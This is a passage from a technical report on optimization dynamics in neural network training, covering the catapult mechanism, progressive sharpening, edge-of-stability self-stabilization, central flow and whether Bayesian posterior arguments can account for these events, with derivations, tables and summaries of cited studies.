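### Why only large steps flatten the valley

The updates also show how much of the flattening would survive if the steps were smaller. The calculation is this report's own. Add the two weight vectors to get $u+v$ and subtract them to get $u-v$. A gradient step multiplies the sum by $1-\eta f/\sqrt N$ and the difference by $1+\eta f/\sqrt N$. The product of their squared lengths is $N^2(\lambda^2 - 4f^2/N)$, so

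$$\lambda_{t+1}^2 - \frac{4f_{t+1}^2}{N} = \left(1-\frac{\eta^2f_t^2}{N}\right)^2\left(\lambda_t^2 - \frac{4f_t^2}{N}\right).$$

Gradient flow conserves $\lambda^2 - 4f^2/N$. This quantity is 0.96 at the start of the example and equals $\lambda^2$ at the end, where $f = 0$, so gradient flow must finish at $\lambda = \sqrt{0.96} \approx 0.98$. Each finite step changes the quantity by order $\eta^2$, and a unit of rescaled time contains $1/\eta$ steps, so the total change goes to zero in proportion to $\eta$.

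The next table repeats the run from the same starting point with other step sizes.

| Step size | Threshold $2/\eta$ | Highest loss | Final $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | none | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| 2.5 | 0.80 | 1.69 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 4.56 | 0.06 |
| 3.5 | 0.57 | 8.62 | 0.29 |
| 4.5 | 0.44 | diverges | none |

The catapult thus occurs only when the step size is large. At small $\eta$, the spike disappears, and so does nearly all of the flattening. However, larger steps don't always lead to flatter minima. A step size of 3.5 produces the taller spike but the sharper minimum, because the catapult only guarantees a final curvature below $2/\eta$. The exact value depends on where the last big jump lands.

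With other labels, the valley may not contain a minimum flat enough for training to settle at. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) works through a network with just two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, whose product should equal 1. At a step size of 0.95, the loss rises tenfold within two steps, and the run settles at a curvature of 2.01, a little under the threshold of 2.11. The curvature at a minimum is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, which can't be less than 2 when $w_1 w_2 = 1$. For any step size above 1, the threshold is below 2, so every minimum is unstable and a catapult can't bring the run to a stable one.

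### Tests in deep networks

Lewkowycz and colleagues first extended the analysis to many examples with inputs of any dimension. The errors on the training examples form a vector, which grows fastest along the kernel's top eigenvector and soon lines up with it. After that, the error vector's length and the kernel's top eigenvalue approximately obey the two equations for a single example.

In 2020 they tested the predicted boundaries at $2/\lambda_0$ and $4/\lambda_0$ on deeper, nonlinear networks with squared-error loss. These included a ReLU network with three hidden layers, trained on MNIST handwritten digits, and a Wide ResNet, an image classifier with broad layers and shortcut connections, trained on CIFAR-10. The results matched the lower boundary well. At learning rates below $2/\lambda_0$, the top kernel eigenvalue stayed roughly constant early in training. Above it, the loss rose and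 recovered in fewer than ten steps, and the eigenvalue ended below $2/\eta$.

ReLU networks trained successfully at learning rates up to about $12/\lambda_0$, above the predicted upper boundary of $4/\lambda_0$. With the smoother tanh nonlinearity, the maximum learning rate was close to the prediction. Lewkowycz and colleagues suggested that ReLU networks have some additional way of reducing curvature.

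They also compared accuracy on new images. When every run had the same number of steps, the best step size was always above $2/\lambda_0$, but this comparison puts small step sizes at a disadvantage because those runs may not get far from the starting point. So they also trained each run for the same rescaled time, then switched every run to the same small step size to even out the mini-batch noise at the end. The Wide ResNet still did best above $2/\lambda_0$. A plainer convolutional network did equally well at every step size up to the maximum, and its accuracy was not correlated with curvature.

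The Wide ResNet result is evidence that a large early step size can change what a network learns. It is weaker evidence that the catapult is responsible, because mini-batch noise also grows with $\eta$, and the runs have equal noise only in the final phase of training that they share. Most of the experiments also used a single random initialization.

Another of their experiments gives more direct evidence on whether the catapult has a lasting effect. They trained a ReLU network on 512 MNIST images for ten steps, then replaced it with a linear approximation whose kernel stayed fixed. With further training, the approximation matched the full network's accuracy for step sizes up to about $4/\lambda_0$. A linear approximation made at step 0 can't do this, because it diverges at any step size above $2/\lambda_0$. The first few steps had thus moved the network to a different region of parameter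 space, and later changes to the kernel mattered comparatively little for accuracy.

The number 12 does not hold for all networks. Kalra and Barkeshli (2023), in *Phase diagram of early training dynamics in deep networks*, measured the sharpness itself in networks of many depths and widths. In a convolutional network with 5 layers and a width of 512, the loss first spiked at a step size of about 2.8 divided by the initial sharpness, and training diverged above about 17. In one with 10 layers and a width of 128, the corresponding figures were about 37 and 48. The deeper, narrower network therefore showed no spike over most of its usable range of step sizes, and its sharpness fell early in training while the loss decreased steadily. With cross-entropy loss, spikes began on average at a step size of about 4 divided by the initial sharpness, or higher.

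Kalra and Barkeshli also checked whether a spike means training has crossed a ridge. They measured the loss along the straight line from the starting weights to the weights after the spike. In the wider network, a ridge appeared on this line only at step sizes above about 5.7, twice the value at which spikes began. In the deeper network, they found no ridge at any step size. A run can therefore pass through weights with a much higher loss on its way to a place it could have reached by going downhill, so the height of a spike doesn't indicate whether two regions are separate.

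### Quadratic models and classification losses

A network that is linear in its weights can't catapult, because its kernel is constant. *Quadratic models for understanding catapult dynamics of neural networks* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) shows that adding a quadratic term is enough to make a catapult possible. It approximates a wide two-layer ReLU network by a function that is quadratic in the weights, and proves that with one training example the catapult occurs at learning rates between $2/\lambda_0$ and $4/\lambda_0$, apart from a narrow margin at each end that shrinks as the network gets wider. The linear network of Lewkowycz and colleagues is a special case of such a quadratic model.

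Meltzer and Liu (2023), in *Catapult Dynamics and Phase Transitions in Quadratic Nets*, explain where the 4 comes from. In the linear network, $N\lambda$ is the sum of the squared weights, so a step shrinks the weights when $\eta\lambda < 4$ and grows them when $\eta\lambda > 4$. A similar rule holds for other quadratic models and for some nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. If every step shrinks the weights, the output can't diverge. This condition isn't necessary for convergence, since one of their networks converged at a learning rate of $4.5/\lambda_0$ after its weights had grown for a while.

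For a two-layer ReLU network with one training example, their proof covers learning rates up to $4/\lambda_0$. They had no proof for rates between $4/\lambda_0$ and $12/\lambda_0$. In their experiments in that range, the final weights could be larger than the initial ones, and more of the hidden neurons output zero. A catapult in a ReLU network therefore need not shrink the weights as it does in the linear model.

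In classification, a model that can separate the classes perfectly can usually keep lowering a loss such as cross-entropy by making its outputs larger, so the loss has no minimum at finite weights. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase*, avoided this by giving the same input both labels, which forces a minimum at finite weights. They proved that on such data a two-layer linear network catapults under logistic and exponential losses, whereas a single-layer one never does. They add that the division into three ranges doesn't apply to linearly separable data.

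The loss can spike and quickly recover even when it has no finite minimum. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) analyses a network with two ReLU neurons and three training points at −1, 0 and 1, with the middle point in one class and the outer two in the other. For a range of starting weights, a large enough step size $\eta$ raises the loss to roughly the size of $\eta$, and two to five updates later the loss is exponentially small. Because there is no minimum to reach, the recovery isn't a move to a flatter one, and the free energy formula doesn't apply directly, since it needs a best parameter in each region.

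These results all concern training on the full data set. Gess and Heydecker (2026) prove in *Large Spikes in Stochastic Gradient Descent* that a linear network of this kind can spike repeatedly when each step uses one randomly chosen example.

### The posterior of the same network

The question about the posterior can be answered by hand, and this derivation is also the report's own. Suppose there are $n$ observations, each with input 1 and label 0, and the statistical model treats each label as the network's output plus standard normal noise. Then $nL_n$ equals $nf^2/2$ up to a constant. The derivation compares the regions around two zero-loss minima that training reaches from the same starting point. Gradient flow leads to a sharp minimum with $\lambda_a = 0.98$, and a step size of 3 leads to a flat one with $\lambda_b = 0.06$.

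The zero-loss set consists of all the weights with $u\cdot v = 0$. Away from the origin it is a smooth surface, and the gradient of $f$ on it has length $\sqrt\lambda$. A small move of distance $d$ at right angles to the surface changes $f$ by $\sqrt\lambda\,d$ and raises the loss to $\lambda d^2/2$. Moves along the surface cost nothing. For the loss to stay below $\varepsilon$, $d$ must be less than $\sqrt{2\varepsilon/\lambda}$ on either side, so a patch of surface with area $A$ has a low-loss volume around it of

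$$V(\varepsilon) \approx 2A\sqrt{\frac{2}{\lambda}}\;\varepsilon^{1/2}.$$

The exponent is the LLC, and it is $1/2$ at every point of the surface. The curvature appears only in the constant in front. (At the origin the gradient of $f$ vanishes, but the LLC is still $1/2$ there for any width above 1.)

For large $n$, integrating $e^{-n\lambda d^2/2}$ across the valley gives the posterior mass near the patch,

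$$A\,\varphi\,\sqrt{\frac{2\pi}{n\lambda}},$$

where $\varphi$ is the prior density there. For two patches of equal area and equal prior density, the flat one has more mass than the sharp one by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_a}{\lambda_b}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.98}{0.06}} \approx 4.$$

The sample size cancels, so the flat patch has four times the mass of the sharp one whether there are a thousand examples or ten million. There is no critical sample size, and the catapult has no Bayesian antecedent.

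Different areas or priors would change the factor of 4 but would not make it depend on $n$. They can even reverse the ranking, because the surface is a cone with very little area near the origin, where the flat minima are. Under a standard normal prior on the weights of the width-100 network, the average $\lambda$ is 2 with no data and 1.98 in the limit of unlimited data, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 in both cases. Almost none of the posterior lies near $\lambda = 0.06$ at any sample size, so the posterior alone gives no reason to expect training to end up there.

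### What the loss curve looks like

The catapult isn't a dynamical transition either, because training only approaches a critical point and never leaves one. The gradient of the loss is $f$ times the gradient of $f$, so its length is $|f|\sqrt\lambda$, which vanishes only where the loss is zero. In the run with a step size of 3, this length is 1 at the start, 2.8 at the peak of the spike and 0.04 at step 4.

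The two-weight network with a target of 1 can also produce the other kind of event, in which training moves from one critical point to another. Its loss has a saddle at the origin, and a run that starts close to it escapes slowly, as already described, with a plateau that remains in the limit of small steps.

A loss curve alone may not distinguish the two. In the run with a width of a million, the loss peaks at about 46,000. At step 5 it is only about 1 percent of that, so on a linear axis that fits the peak, the first five steps look like zero and the curve shows a plateau, a spike and a drop. A logarithmic axis removes the plateau and shows the loss growing about fourfold per step from the start. Rerunning with a step size of 1 also removes the spike.

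In this model, an output of zero on the training example means an output of zero on every input, so the sharp and flat minima compute the same function. The catapult leaves the weights permanently smaller, but the network behaves exactly as it would have after training with small steps. Judged by behaviour, then, no developmental stage has occurred. In larger networks, however, two minima can agree on the training data and differ on new data, as the Wide ResNet's accuracy suggests.

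An estimated LLC can mislead here, as the loss can. Lau and colleagues' estimator adds a penalty that keeps its random walk close to the trained weights. In a direction with little curvature, the penalty may stop the walk before the loss does. If the penalty and the loss pull equally hard across the valley, that direction contributes $1/4$ to the estimate instead of $1/2$. The estimate could therefore fall during a catapult while the true LLC stayed the same. Repeating the estimate with a weaker penalty, or with more weight on the loss, would help reveal the error.

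## Progressive sharpening and self-stabilization in full-batch training on CIFAR-10

The linear network's catapult happened once because its sharpness started above $2/\eta$, then fell below it and stayed there. In deeper networks, the sharpness usually starts well below $2/\eta$ and rises to it during training. Cohen and colleagues called this rise progressive sharpening and found it in most of the networks they trained with full-batch gradient descent. When the sharpness reaches $2/\eta$, it stops rising and the run enters the edge of stability.

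### The climb to the threshold

Their main example is a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 200 tanh neurons, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. At a step size of 2/600, the sharpness threshold is 600. With mean squared error, the network reached 99% training accuracy without its sharpness reaching that threshold. The sharpness dipped briefly at the start, then rose for the rest of training.

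At a step size of 0.01, the same network's sharpness reached the threshold of 200 partway through training. The weights then began to swing along the top eigenvector of the Hessian, a little further each time. At first the swings were too small to affect the loss, which kept falling smoothly, but about 215 steps after the crossing the loss spiked. It then came back down and continued to fall over longer periods, with more short rises, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200.

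A quadratic approximation can't account for this. Cohen and colleagues tested it by switching, at several points in a run, from the real loss to the quadratic that matched it there. Before the threshold, the quadratic gave nearly the same loss curve as the real network, but after it, training on the quadratic quickly diverged while the real run kept making progress.

Eleven fully connected and convolutional architectures showed the same pattern, each with both mean squared error and cross-entropy, as did a transformer trained on Wikipedia text and a deep linear network trained on random data. The sharpness rose a lot in standard image classifiers trained on all of CIFAR-10. When Cohen and colleagues numerically approximated gradient flow for a VGG-type convolutional network, the sharpness went from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To stay below the threshold on that path, gradient descent would need a step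 size under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, where the threshold is 12.5, training took 329 steps.

Sharpness rises further when the network is deeper or narrower, or when the dataset is larger. In a wide, shallow network trained on an easy task, it may never reach the threshold at a sensible step size. With cross-entropy, sharpness also tends to fall near the end of training, because the loss curves less once the predicted probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

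Cohen and colleagues trained a network at a step size of 2/200 until the sharpness levelled off at 200, then cut the step size to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at 300. This shows that the step size, and not the network and data alone, had kept the sharpness at 200.

### Turbulence at the threshold

Damian and colleagues trained a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 with $\eta = 0.02$, so the threshold was 100. The sharpness reached this threshold after about 2,200 steps, or 44 units of rescaled time, and stayed near it afterwards.

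*Rod Flow* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) divides runs like this into three periods, which it calls "phases". In the first, the loss falls at every step and gradient flow is a good approximation. The second begins when the sharpness reaches $2/\eta$. The gradient norm has large spikes, and the loss and sharpness fluctuate with it. Regis and Chewi attribute this to the catapult mechanism, except that progressive sharpening keeps pushing the sharpness back over the threshold, so one catapult follows another. In the third, the sharpness stays close to $2/\eta$ and the swings continue, but their size changes smoothly. The boundaries between phases are based on the sharpness and the gradient, not on any measurement of what the network has learned.

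### How growing swings lower the sharpness

Why doesn't the run diverge? Damian and colleagues answer by expanding the loss to third order, one order more than usual. Let $S(\theta)$ be the sharpness, let $\theta^*$ be a point where it is exactly $2/\eta$, and let $u$ be the top eigenvector there. The derivation follows two numbers. One is $x$, the displacement of the weights from $\theta^*$ along $u$. The other is $y$, the amount by which the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$. Two constants describe the landscape:

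$$\alpha = -\nabla L\cdot\nabla S, \qquad \beta = \|\nabla S\|^2 .$$

Here $\alpha$ is the rate at which gradient flow raises the sharpness, per unit of rescaled time, and $\beta$ measures how steeply the sharpness varies with the weights. (Neither has anything to do with the regions $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of the posterior.)

1. **Sharpening.** While $x$ is small, a step moves the weights by $-\eta\nabla L$. This changes the sharpness by $-\eta\nabla L\cdot\nabla S$, so $y$ rises by $\eta\alpha$ per step.
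2. **Growth along the top eigenvector.** In the direction $u$ the loss is nearly a parabola with curvature $2/\eta + y$. A step multiplies $x$ by $1-\eta(2/\eta+y)$, which is $-(1+\eta y)$. Once $y$ is positive, $x$ changes sign at every step and grows.
3. **The cubic term.** Large swings carry the weights to places where the curvature differs. The third-order term adds $\tfrac12x^2\,\nabla^3L(u,u)$ to the gradient, and $\nabla^3L(u,u)$ is the gradient of the curvature along $u$, which is $\nabla S$. A step against this extra gradient lowers the sharpness by $\eta\beta x^2/2$. Because $x$ enters as a square, the push is the same on both sides of the valley. The swings themselves cancel over two steps, and the push accumulates.
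4. **Return to stability.** When $x^2$ exceeds $2\alpha/\beta$, the push outweighs the sharpening and $y$ starts to fall. It drops below zero, the swings shrink, the push fades with them, and sharpening takes over again.

Together these steps give the two coupled updates

$$x_{t+1} = -(1+\eta y_t)\,x_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta\left(\alpha - \frac{\beta x_t^2}{2}\right).$$

Damian and colleagues call the mechanism self-stabilization. For a general loss the updates are approximate, but they also give a three-parameter loss that follows them exactly:

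$$L(x,q,z) = \frac12\left(\frac2\eta+\sqrt\beta\,q\right)x^2 - \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt\beta}\,q - z .$$

This is a valley with its floor at $x=0$. The floor slopes downhill as $q$ or $z$ increases, and the walls get steeper as $q$ increases, with $y = \sqrt\beta\,q$. Gradient descent therefore drives $q$ up until the walls are too steep for the step size. It then oscillates across the valley, which pushes $q$ back down. Meanwhile, $z$ increases by $\eta$ at every step, which produces the lasting progress.

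### How long a cycle takes

Since $x$ flips sign at every step, it is easier to follow its size $X = |x|$. In rescaled time, and for small $\eta$, the updates become

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = XY, \qquad \frac{dY}{dt} = \alpha - \frac{\beta X^2}{2},$$

where $Y$ is the smooth version of $y$. Damian and colleagues relate these equations to the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey. Excess sharpness is like the prey, which lets the predators multiply. The swings are like the predators, which thin out the prey and then dwindle. The two effects balance at $Y = 0$ and $X = \delta$, where

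$$\delta = \sqrt{\frac{2\alpha}{\beta}} .$$

The length of a small cycle follows from the equations near this balance point. The calculation is this report's own. Write $X = \delta+\xi$ and keep only first-order terms:

$$\frac{d\xi}{dt} = \delta Y, \qquad \frac{dY}{dt} = -\beta\delta\,\xi, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d^2\xi}{dt^2} = -\beta\delta^2\xi = -2\alpha\,\xi .$$

This is the equation of a pendulum with small swings. Its period is $2\pi/\sqrt{2\alpha}$ in rescaled time, or

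$$\frac{2\pi}{\eta\sqrt{2\alpha}}$$

steps. For $\eta = 0.02$ and $\alpha = 2$ that comes to about 157 steps. The value $\alpha = 2$ is illustrative, but it is a reasonable size for the run above, where the sharpness gained at most 100 in 44 units of time, an average of no more than 2.3 per unit.

Larger cycles take longer. The equations conserve $h(X^2/\delta^2) + Y^2/\alpha$, where $h(s) = s-\log s-1$, so a large cycle can be calculated too. The next table, also this report's own calculation, shows one cycle in which the swings are at a hundredth of their balance size when the sharpness crosses 100. The last column gives the loss that the swings add, $x^2/\eta$, as a multiple of the loss they add at the balance point.

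| Moment | Steps since the crossing | Swing size $X/\delta$ | Sharpness | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness crosses 100 | 0 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.0001 |
| Sharpness peaks | 108 | 1 | 104 | 1 |
| Loss peaks | 129 | 3.4 | 100 | 11.7 |
| Sharpness is lowest | 150 | 1 | 96 | 1 |
| Sharpness crosses 100 again | 258 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.0001 |

The added loss is above its balance level for only about 42 of the 258 steps. The cycle therefore appears on a loss curve as a long quiet stretch, a spike, and a steep drop. The sharpness stays within about 4% of the threshold.

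Under the two equations, such cycles would repeat forever at the same size, but in real networks they die down. Damian and colleagues tracked a fully connected and a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a small transformer on movie-review sentences. In these networks, the swings settled at the predicted size $\delta$ after a few cycles. This is likely because the loss also curves in other directions, and that curvature acts like friction, gradually undoing the displacement through which the swings lowered the sharpness. This damping would also explain why Regis and Chewi see turbulence first and smooth swings later.

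The predictions closely matched the loss, the sharpness and the path through parameter space, but the tests covered only a favourable stretch of training. Damian and colleagues stopped each test when the second-largest eigenvalue reached $1.9/\eta$, because their theory covers only one unstable direction. Other eigenvalues usually reach the stability threshold later in training, and the motion then looks much more erratic.

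### The constrained problem and the central flow

Averaged over many steps, the swings go nowhere and the sharpness stays put, while the weights keep moving in all the other directions. Damian and colleagues show that gradient descent therefore stays close to a path that solves a constrained problem:

$$\min_\theta L(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad S(\theta)\le\frac2\eta .$$

In the three-parameter valley, $x$ and $q$ stay at zero along the constrained path while $z$ increases. The proof covers only on the order of $1/(\eta\sqrt\alpha)$ steps and doesn't establish that a run reaches a solution of the constrained problem.

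Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, reach almost the same path by a shorter route, which also works with several unstable directions. They average the gradient over the swings. The term that drives the swings averages to zero, and the cubic term leaves a penalty on sharpness:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla L - \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\nabla S ,$$

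where $\sigma^2$ is the average of $x^2$. To find $\sigma^2$ they require the sharpness to stay at $2/\eta$. The only value that achieves this is $2\alpha/\beta$, which is $\delta^2$ again. The resulting equation, the central flow, removes from the gradient exactly the part that would raise the sharpness. Below the threshold, $\sigma^2$ is zero and the central flow is ordinary gradient flow. With several eigenvalues at the threshold, a matrix takes the place of $\sigma^2$ and holds down each of them.

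One test of the central flow used a vision transformer, a network that reads an image as a sequence of patches, trained on a subset of CIFAR-10 with $\eta = 0.01$. The top eigenvalue reached 200 at about step 2,900, and a second eigenvalue reached it at about step 3,600. The central flow stayed close to the real run through both events, while gradient flow drifted steadily away. The central flow approximation is less accurate at larger step sizes and after large spikes, and it is less accurate with cross-entropy than with squared error.

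The central flow splits the jagged loss curve into two parts. With one unstable direction, the time-averaged loss is

$$L(\theta_{\text{central}}) + \frac{\sigma^2}{\eta},$$

where the first term is the loss on the valley floor and the second comes from the swings. The first term never rises. It does fall more slowly than gradient flow would lower it from the same point, because the constraint takes away part of the gradient.

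Rod Flow is a more literal model of the same motion. Regis and Chewi treat two successive weight vectors as the ends of a rod and write equations for its midpoint and length. They evaluate the gradient at both ends, which are points that training actually reaches, whereas the central flow evaluates it at the middle. The central flow's equation for the path approximates theirs. In their tests, Rod Flow was more accurate than the central flow on a convolutional network and somewhat less accurate on a fully connected network and a transformer. They started every comparison after the turbulent period because no smooth equation can reproduce its abrupt jumps.

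### Why the sharpness rises, and why it stops at $2/\eta$

All of these accounts assume that $\alpha$ is positive. In February 2026, Regis and Chewi still listed the cause of progressive sharpening as unexplained. There is no general explanation for large networks, but a very small model shows one way sharpening can happen.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Example of Edge-of-Stability and Progressive Sharpening*, study a network with three weights and two inputs. Its output is $a(b_1x_1+b_2x_2)$ and the correct answer is simply $x_2$. The irrelevant input $x_1$ has a large variance $v_1$ and the useful input $x_2$ a small variance $v_2$, so the loss is

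$$L = \tfrac12 v_1(ab_1)^2 + \tfrac12 v_2(ab_2-1)^2 .$$

Training has to bring $ab_2$ up to 1, partly by increasing $a$. But $a$ also multiplies the irrelevant input, and the sharpness is close to $v_1a^2$, so learning the task raises the sharpness. When the sharpness passes the threshold, $b_1$ starts to oscillate and the loss spikes, even though $b_1$ has no part in the right answer. The oscillations push $a$ back down. Liu and colleagues prove that from suitable starting points the sharpness rises above $2.37/\eta$ and then falls back to about $2/\eta$, though they artificially limit the size of $b_1$ to prevent anomalous behaviour. They based the model on earlier findings about image classifiers, in which large but uninformative features such as background colour drove the oscillations.

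The model also shows what determines $\alpha$. With $b_1$ near zero, differentiating the loss and the sharpness gives

$$\alpha = 2v_1v_2\,ab_2\,(1-ab_2),$$

a formula derived for this report. The variances of the data appear in it, and so does the distance still to go, $1-ab_2$. Sharpening stops when the task is learned. $\eta$ doesn't appear.

Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, addresses the other half of the puzzle, why the curvature ends up at $2/\eta$ in particular. Let $d_k$ be the $k$-th step and $r_k$ a weighted average of the curvature along it. The change in loss is exactly

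$$L(\theta_{k+1})-L(\theta_k) = -\frac{\|d_k\|^2}{2}\left(\frac2\eta - r_k\right).$$

Adding up all the steps gives the average of $r_k$, weighted by squared step length:

$$\overline r = \frac2\eta - \frac{2(L_{\text{start}}-L_{\text{end}})}{E}, \qquad E = \sum_k\|d_k\|^2 .$$

The loss can only fall by a finite amount, so if $E$ keeps growing, the last term must shrink to zero and the average curvature must approach $2/\eta$.

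How much this explains depends on whether $E$ grows. Suppose $\eta = 0.02$ and the loss falls by 1 over the run. If the run stays close to gradient flow, $E\approx\eta\times1 = 0.02$ and the formula gives an average of about $100-100 = 0$, so it doesn't require high sharpness. For the average to reach 90, $E$ has to be 0.2, ten times as large. Back-and-forth swings can account for the increase, since they cover distance without lowering the loss much. Litman's result shows that a run that keeps swinging must do so across walls with curvature near $2/\eta$. It doesn't explain why the sharpness climbs towards that threshold, and Litman adds that it can't predict how long a run stays there.

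The final sharpness also depends on depth. A two-layer linear network can catapult to a sharpness far below the threshold, as the run that ended at 0.06 did. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) analyses a four-layer network with one weight per layer and the loss $\tfrac12(1-xyzw)^2$. It proves that for small enough $\eta$ and a sizeable range of starting points, the final sharpness lies between $2/\eta-\tfrac{20}{3}\eta$ and $2/\eta$. The paper's shallower models lack the higher-order terms that bring the sharpness into this narrow range. The proof is local, because further away tiny changes in the starting point can lead to quite different end points.

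### What sets the timing

The height of the plateau and the time of arrival have different causes. $\eta$ sets the threshold at $2/\eta$, whatever the data. The data, the architecture and the loss function set $\alpha$ at each point in parameter space, whatever the step size. If the sharpness starts at $S_0$ and $\alpha$ stays constant, it reaches the threshold after about

$$\frac{2/\eta-S_0}{\eta\,\alpha}$$

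steps. With $S_0 = 10$ and $\alpha = 2$, this gives 2,250 steps at $\eta = 0.02$ and 9,500 at $\eta = 0.01$. Doubling $\alpha$ to 4 at the larger step size brings arrival forward to step 1,125. A change of dataset can therefore shift the event as much as a change of step size can.

In rescaled time, the first two arrivals are at 45 and 95. An escape from a saddle would have come at nearly the same rescaled time in both runs. (After arrival the separation is less clean, because $\eta$ determines which weights the run visits and so which values of $\alpha$ it meets.)

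The cycles are harder to classify than the arrival at the edge because their period in rescaled time, $2\pi/\sqrt{2\alpha}$, contains no $\eta$. Two runs that reach the edge with similar $\alpha$ will show cycles of similar length in rescaled time, so someone who halves the step size only once could mistake the cycles for a feature of the data. The cycles disappear only when $2/\eta$ is higher than the highest sharpness on the gradient flow path, which for the VGG network means a step size below 0.0009.

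Sharpness rises further on larger datasets, so when $\eta$ is fixed and $n$ varies, training may reach the edge of stability only above a certain sample size. A smaller step size raises the sharpness threshold, which moves this sample size upwards or removes it. It can look like the critical sample size of a Bayesian phase transition, but that is a property of the posterior and doesn't depend on the step size.

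### What can pass for a stage boundary

When training reaches the edge of stability, several curves change at about the same time. The sharpness stops climbing, the gradient's length jumps, and the loss becomes jagged and may fall more slowly on average. An observer who doesn't know the step size could easily conclude that the network had finished one stage of learning and begun another, but anyone who knows it can predict the height of the sharpness plateau before training starts. When a second eigenvalue reaches the edge, as at step 3,600 in the vision transformer, the curves can change again without the network gaining any new ability.

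A single cycle is even easier to misread, because a new ability often also appears as a sudden drop in loss after a quiet stretch. In the cycle calculated above, the drop only removes loss that the swings added in the preceding steps. In their central flow paper, Cohen and colleagues also showed that the network's output on a single image fluctuated erratically along the real path but changed smoothly along the central flow. So a jump in a behavioural measure isn't proof of a stage either, unless it lasts.

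Averaging the weights over a few dozen steps before measuring removes most of the oscillation. If a drop in loss remains at the averaged weights, it happened on the valley floor and is worth examining. A run at the edge of stability can still pass through developmental stages, and the constraint on sharpness may affect which solution it finds, but the spike alone is not evidence of either.

Arrival at the edge isn't a dynamical transition either. A dynamical transition would take training from one critical point to another, but $\alpha$ is positive at the balance point, so the gradient of the loss can't be zero there.

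### Could a restricted prior rescue a Bayesian reading?

As with the catapult, the posterior does not support a transition in the four-weight network of Zhu and colleagues. The minima again form a smooth surface with equal loss and equal LLC, so more data never reverses their order in the posterior.

A defender of the Bayesian reading could reply that this is the wrong posterior and propose a prior that is zero wherever the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$. The central flow lends the idea some support, because $\eta$ affects the flow only by setting its speed and the region $S\le2/\eta$. The argument that follows is this report's own.

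If every good solution is sharper than $2/\eta$, the posterior under such a prior concentrates, as data accumulate, on the best point still allowed. That point lies on the boundary of the allowed region, where the sharpness is exactly $2/\eta$, the same as in the training run.

The restriction can even move a Bayesian phase transition. Recall the made-up example in which one region had a loss lower by 0.01 and an LLC higher by 1, and overtook its rival at 647 examples. Suppose its minimum has a sharpness of 150. At $\eta = 0.02$ the restricted prior excludes that minimum. Say the best point left in the region, on the boundary, has a loss only 0.004 below the rival's. At that point the loss still slopes towards the forbidden side, so in this one direction the low-loss volume shrinks like $\varepsilon$ instead of $\sqrt\varepsilon$. This adds 1/2 to the exponent, and the crossing equation becomes

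$$-0.004\,n + 1.5\log n = 0,$$

with its solution at about $n = 3{,}003$. At $\eta = 0.01$ the threshold is 200, the minimum is allowed again and the crossing returns to 647. A posterior with $\eta$ in its prior can thus have a critical sample size that depends on $\eta$.

The restricted prior still can't reproduce the event seen in training. In the tanh network, the sharpness climbed to the threshold while the dataset stayed at 5,000 images. A dataset of that size gives one restricted posterior, which has no arrival time and no cycles. The real run also leaves the allowed region repeatedly. In the cycle calculated above, the sharpness reaches 104, where the restricted prior puts no probability, so the prior describes at best the averaged path.

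Calling this restriction a prior is also a problem because stability depends on the sharpness of the training loss, which depends on the training data, whereas a prior has to be fixed before the data arrive. Using the sharpness of the expected loss over all possible data would avoid this, but that sharpness doesn't determine whether gradient descent is stable. The restriction would also have to change with the optimizer. Polyak momentum raises the stability threshold, so two engineers with the same network, data and beliefs would need different priors if only one of them used momentum.

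The restricted prior can describe where a run with a given step size may settle, but its boundary comes from the stability of gradient descent, so the prior can't independently explain that boundary.

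## Learning-rate sweeps that show which events depend on the step size

Two runs that start from the same weights and follow the gradient flow path should have the same curves in rescaled time. If the curves separate, the step size has begun to matter. Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, tested this on CIFAR-10 with a small fully connected network (MLP), a convolutional network (CNN) and a vision transformer with three blocks. They used ten optimizers and learning rates from $10^{-7}$ to 1, with six values per factor of ten. All runs of a network started from the same weights, used batches of 4,096 images and were planned to last 200,000 steps.

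### One clock for ten optimizers

With momentum, a gradient contributes to many later steps. Heavy-ball momentum with $\beta = 0.9$ applies each gradient at full weight, then at 0.9, 0.81 and so on. These weights add up to 10, so the network moves about ten times as far as the learning rate suggests. Lee and Lee call the sum $Q(1)$ and define the effective learning rate as

$$h = \eta\,Q(1).$$

Rescaled time then becomes $h$ times the number of steps. For plain SGD, $Q(1) = 1$ and nothing changes.

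Lee and Lee plotted all 338 MLP runs that didn't diverge against this clock. At low rates, the loss and sharpness curves overlapped almost perfectly, whatever the optimizer. The sharpness fell and then rose. The loss hardly changed until the sharpness began to rise, then dropped faster. The curves for the CNN and the transformer had their own shapes, but the sharpness again fell and then rose.

The effective learning rates $h$ fall into three regimes according to the network's state at the end of training. In the low regime, a higher $h$ gives lower final sharpness, and the loss has barely moved. In the middle regime, a higher $h$ gives higher final sharpness and a much lower loss. In the high regime, the run is at the edge of stability and the sharpness is proportional to $1/h$.

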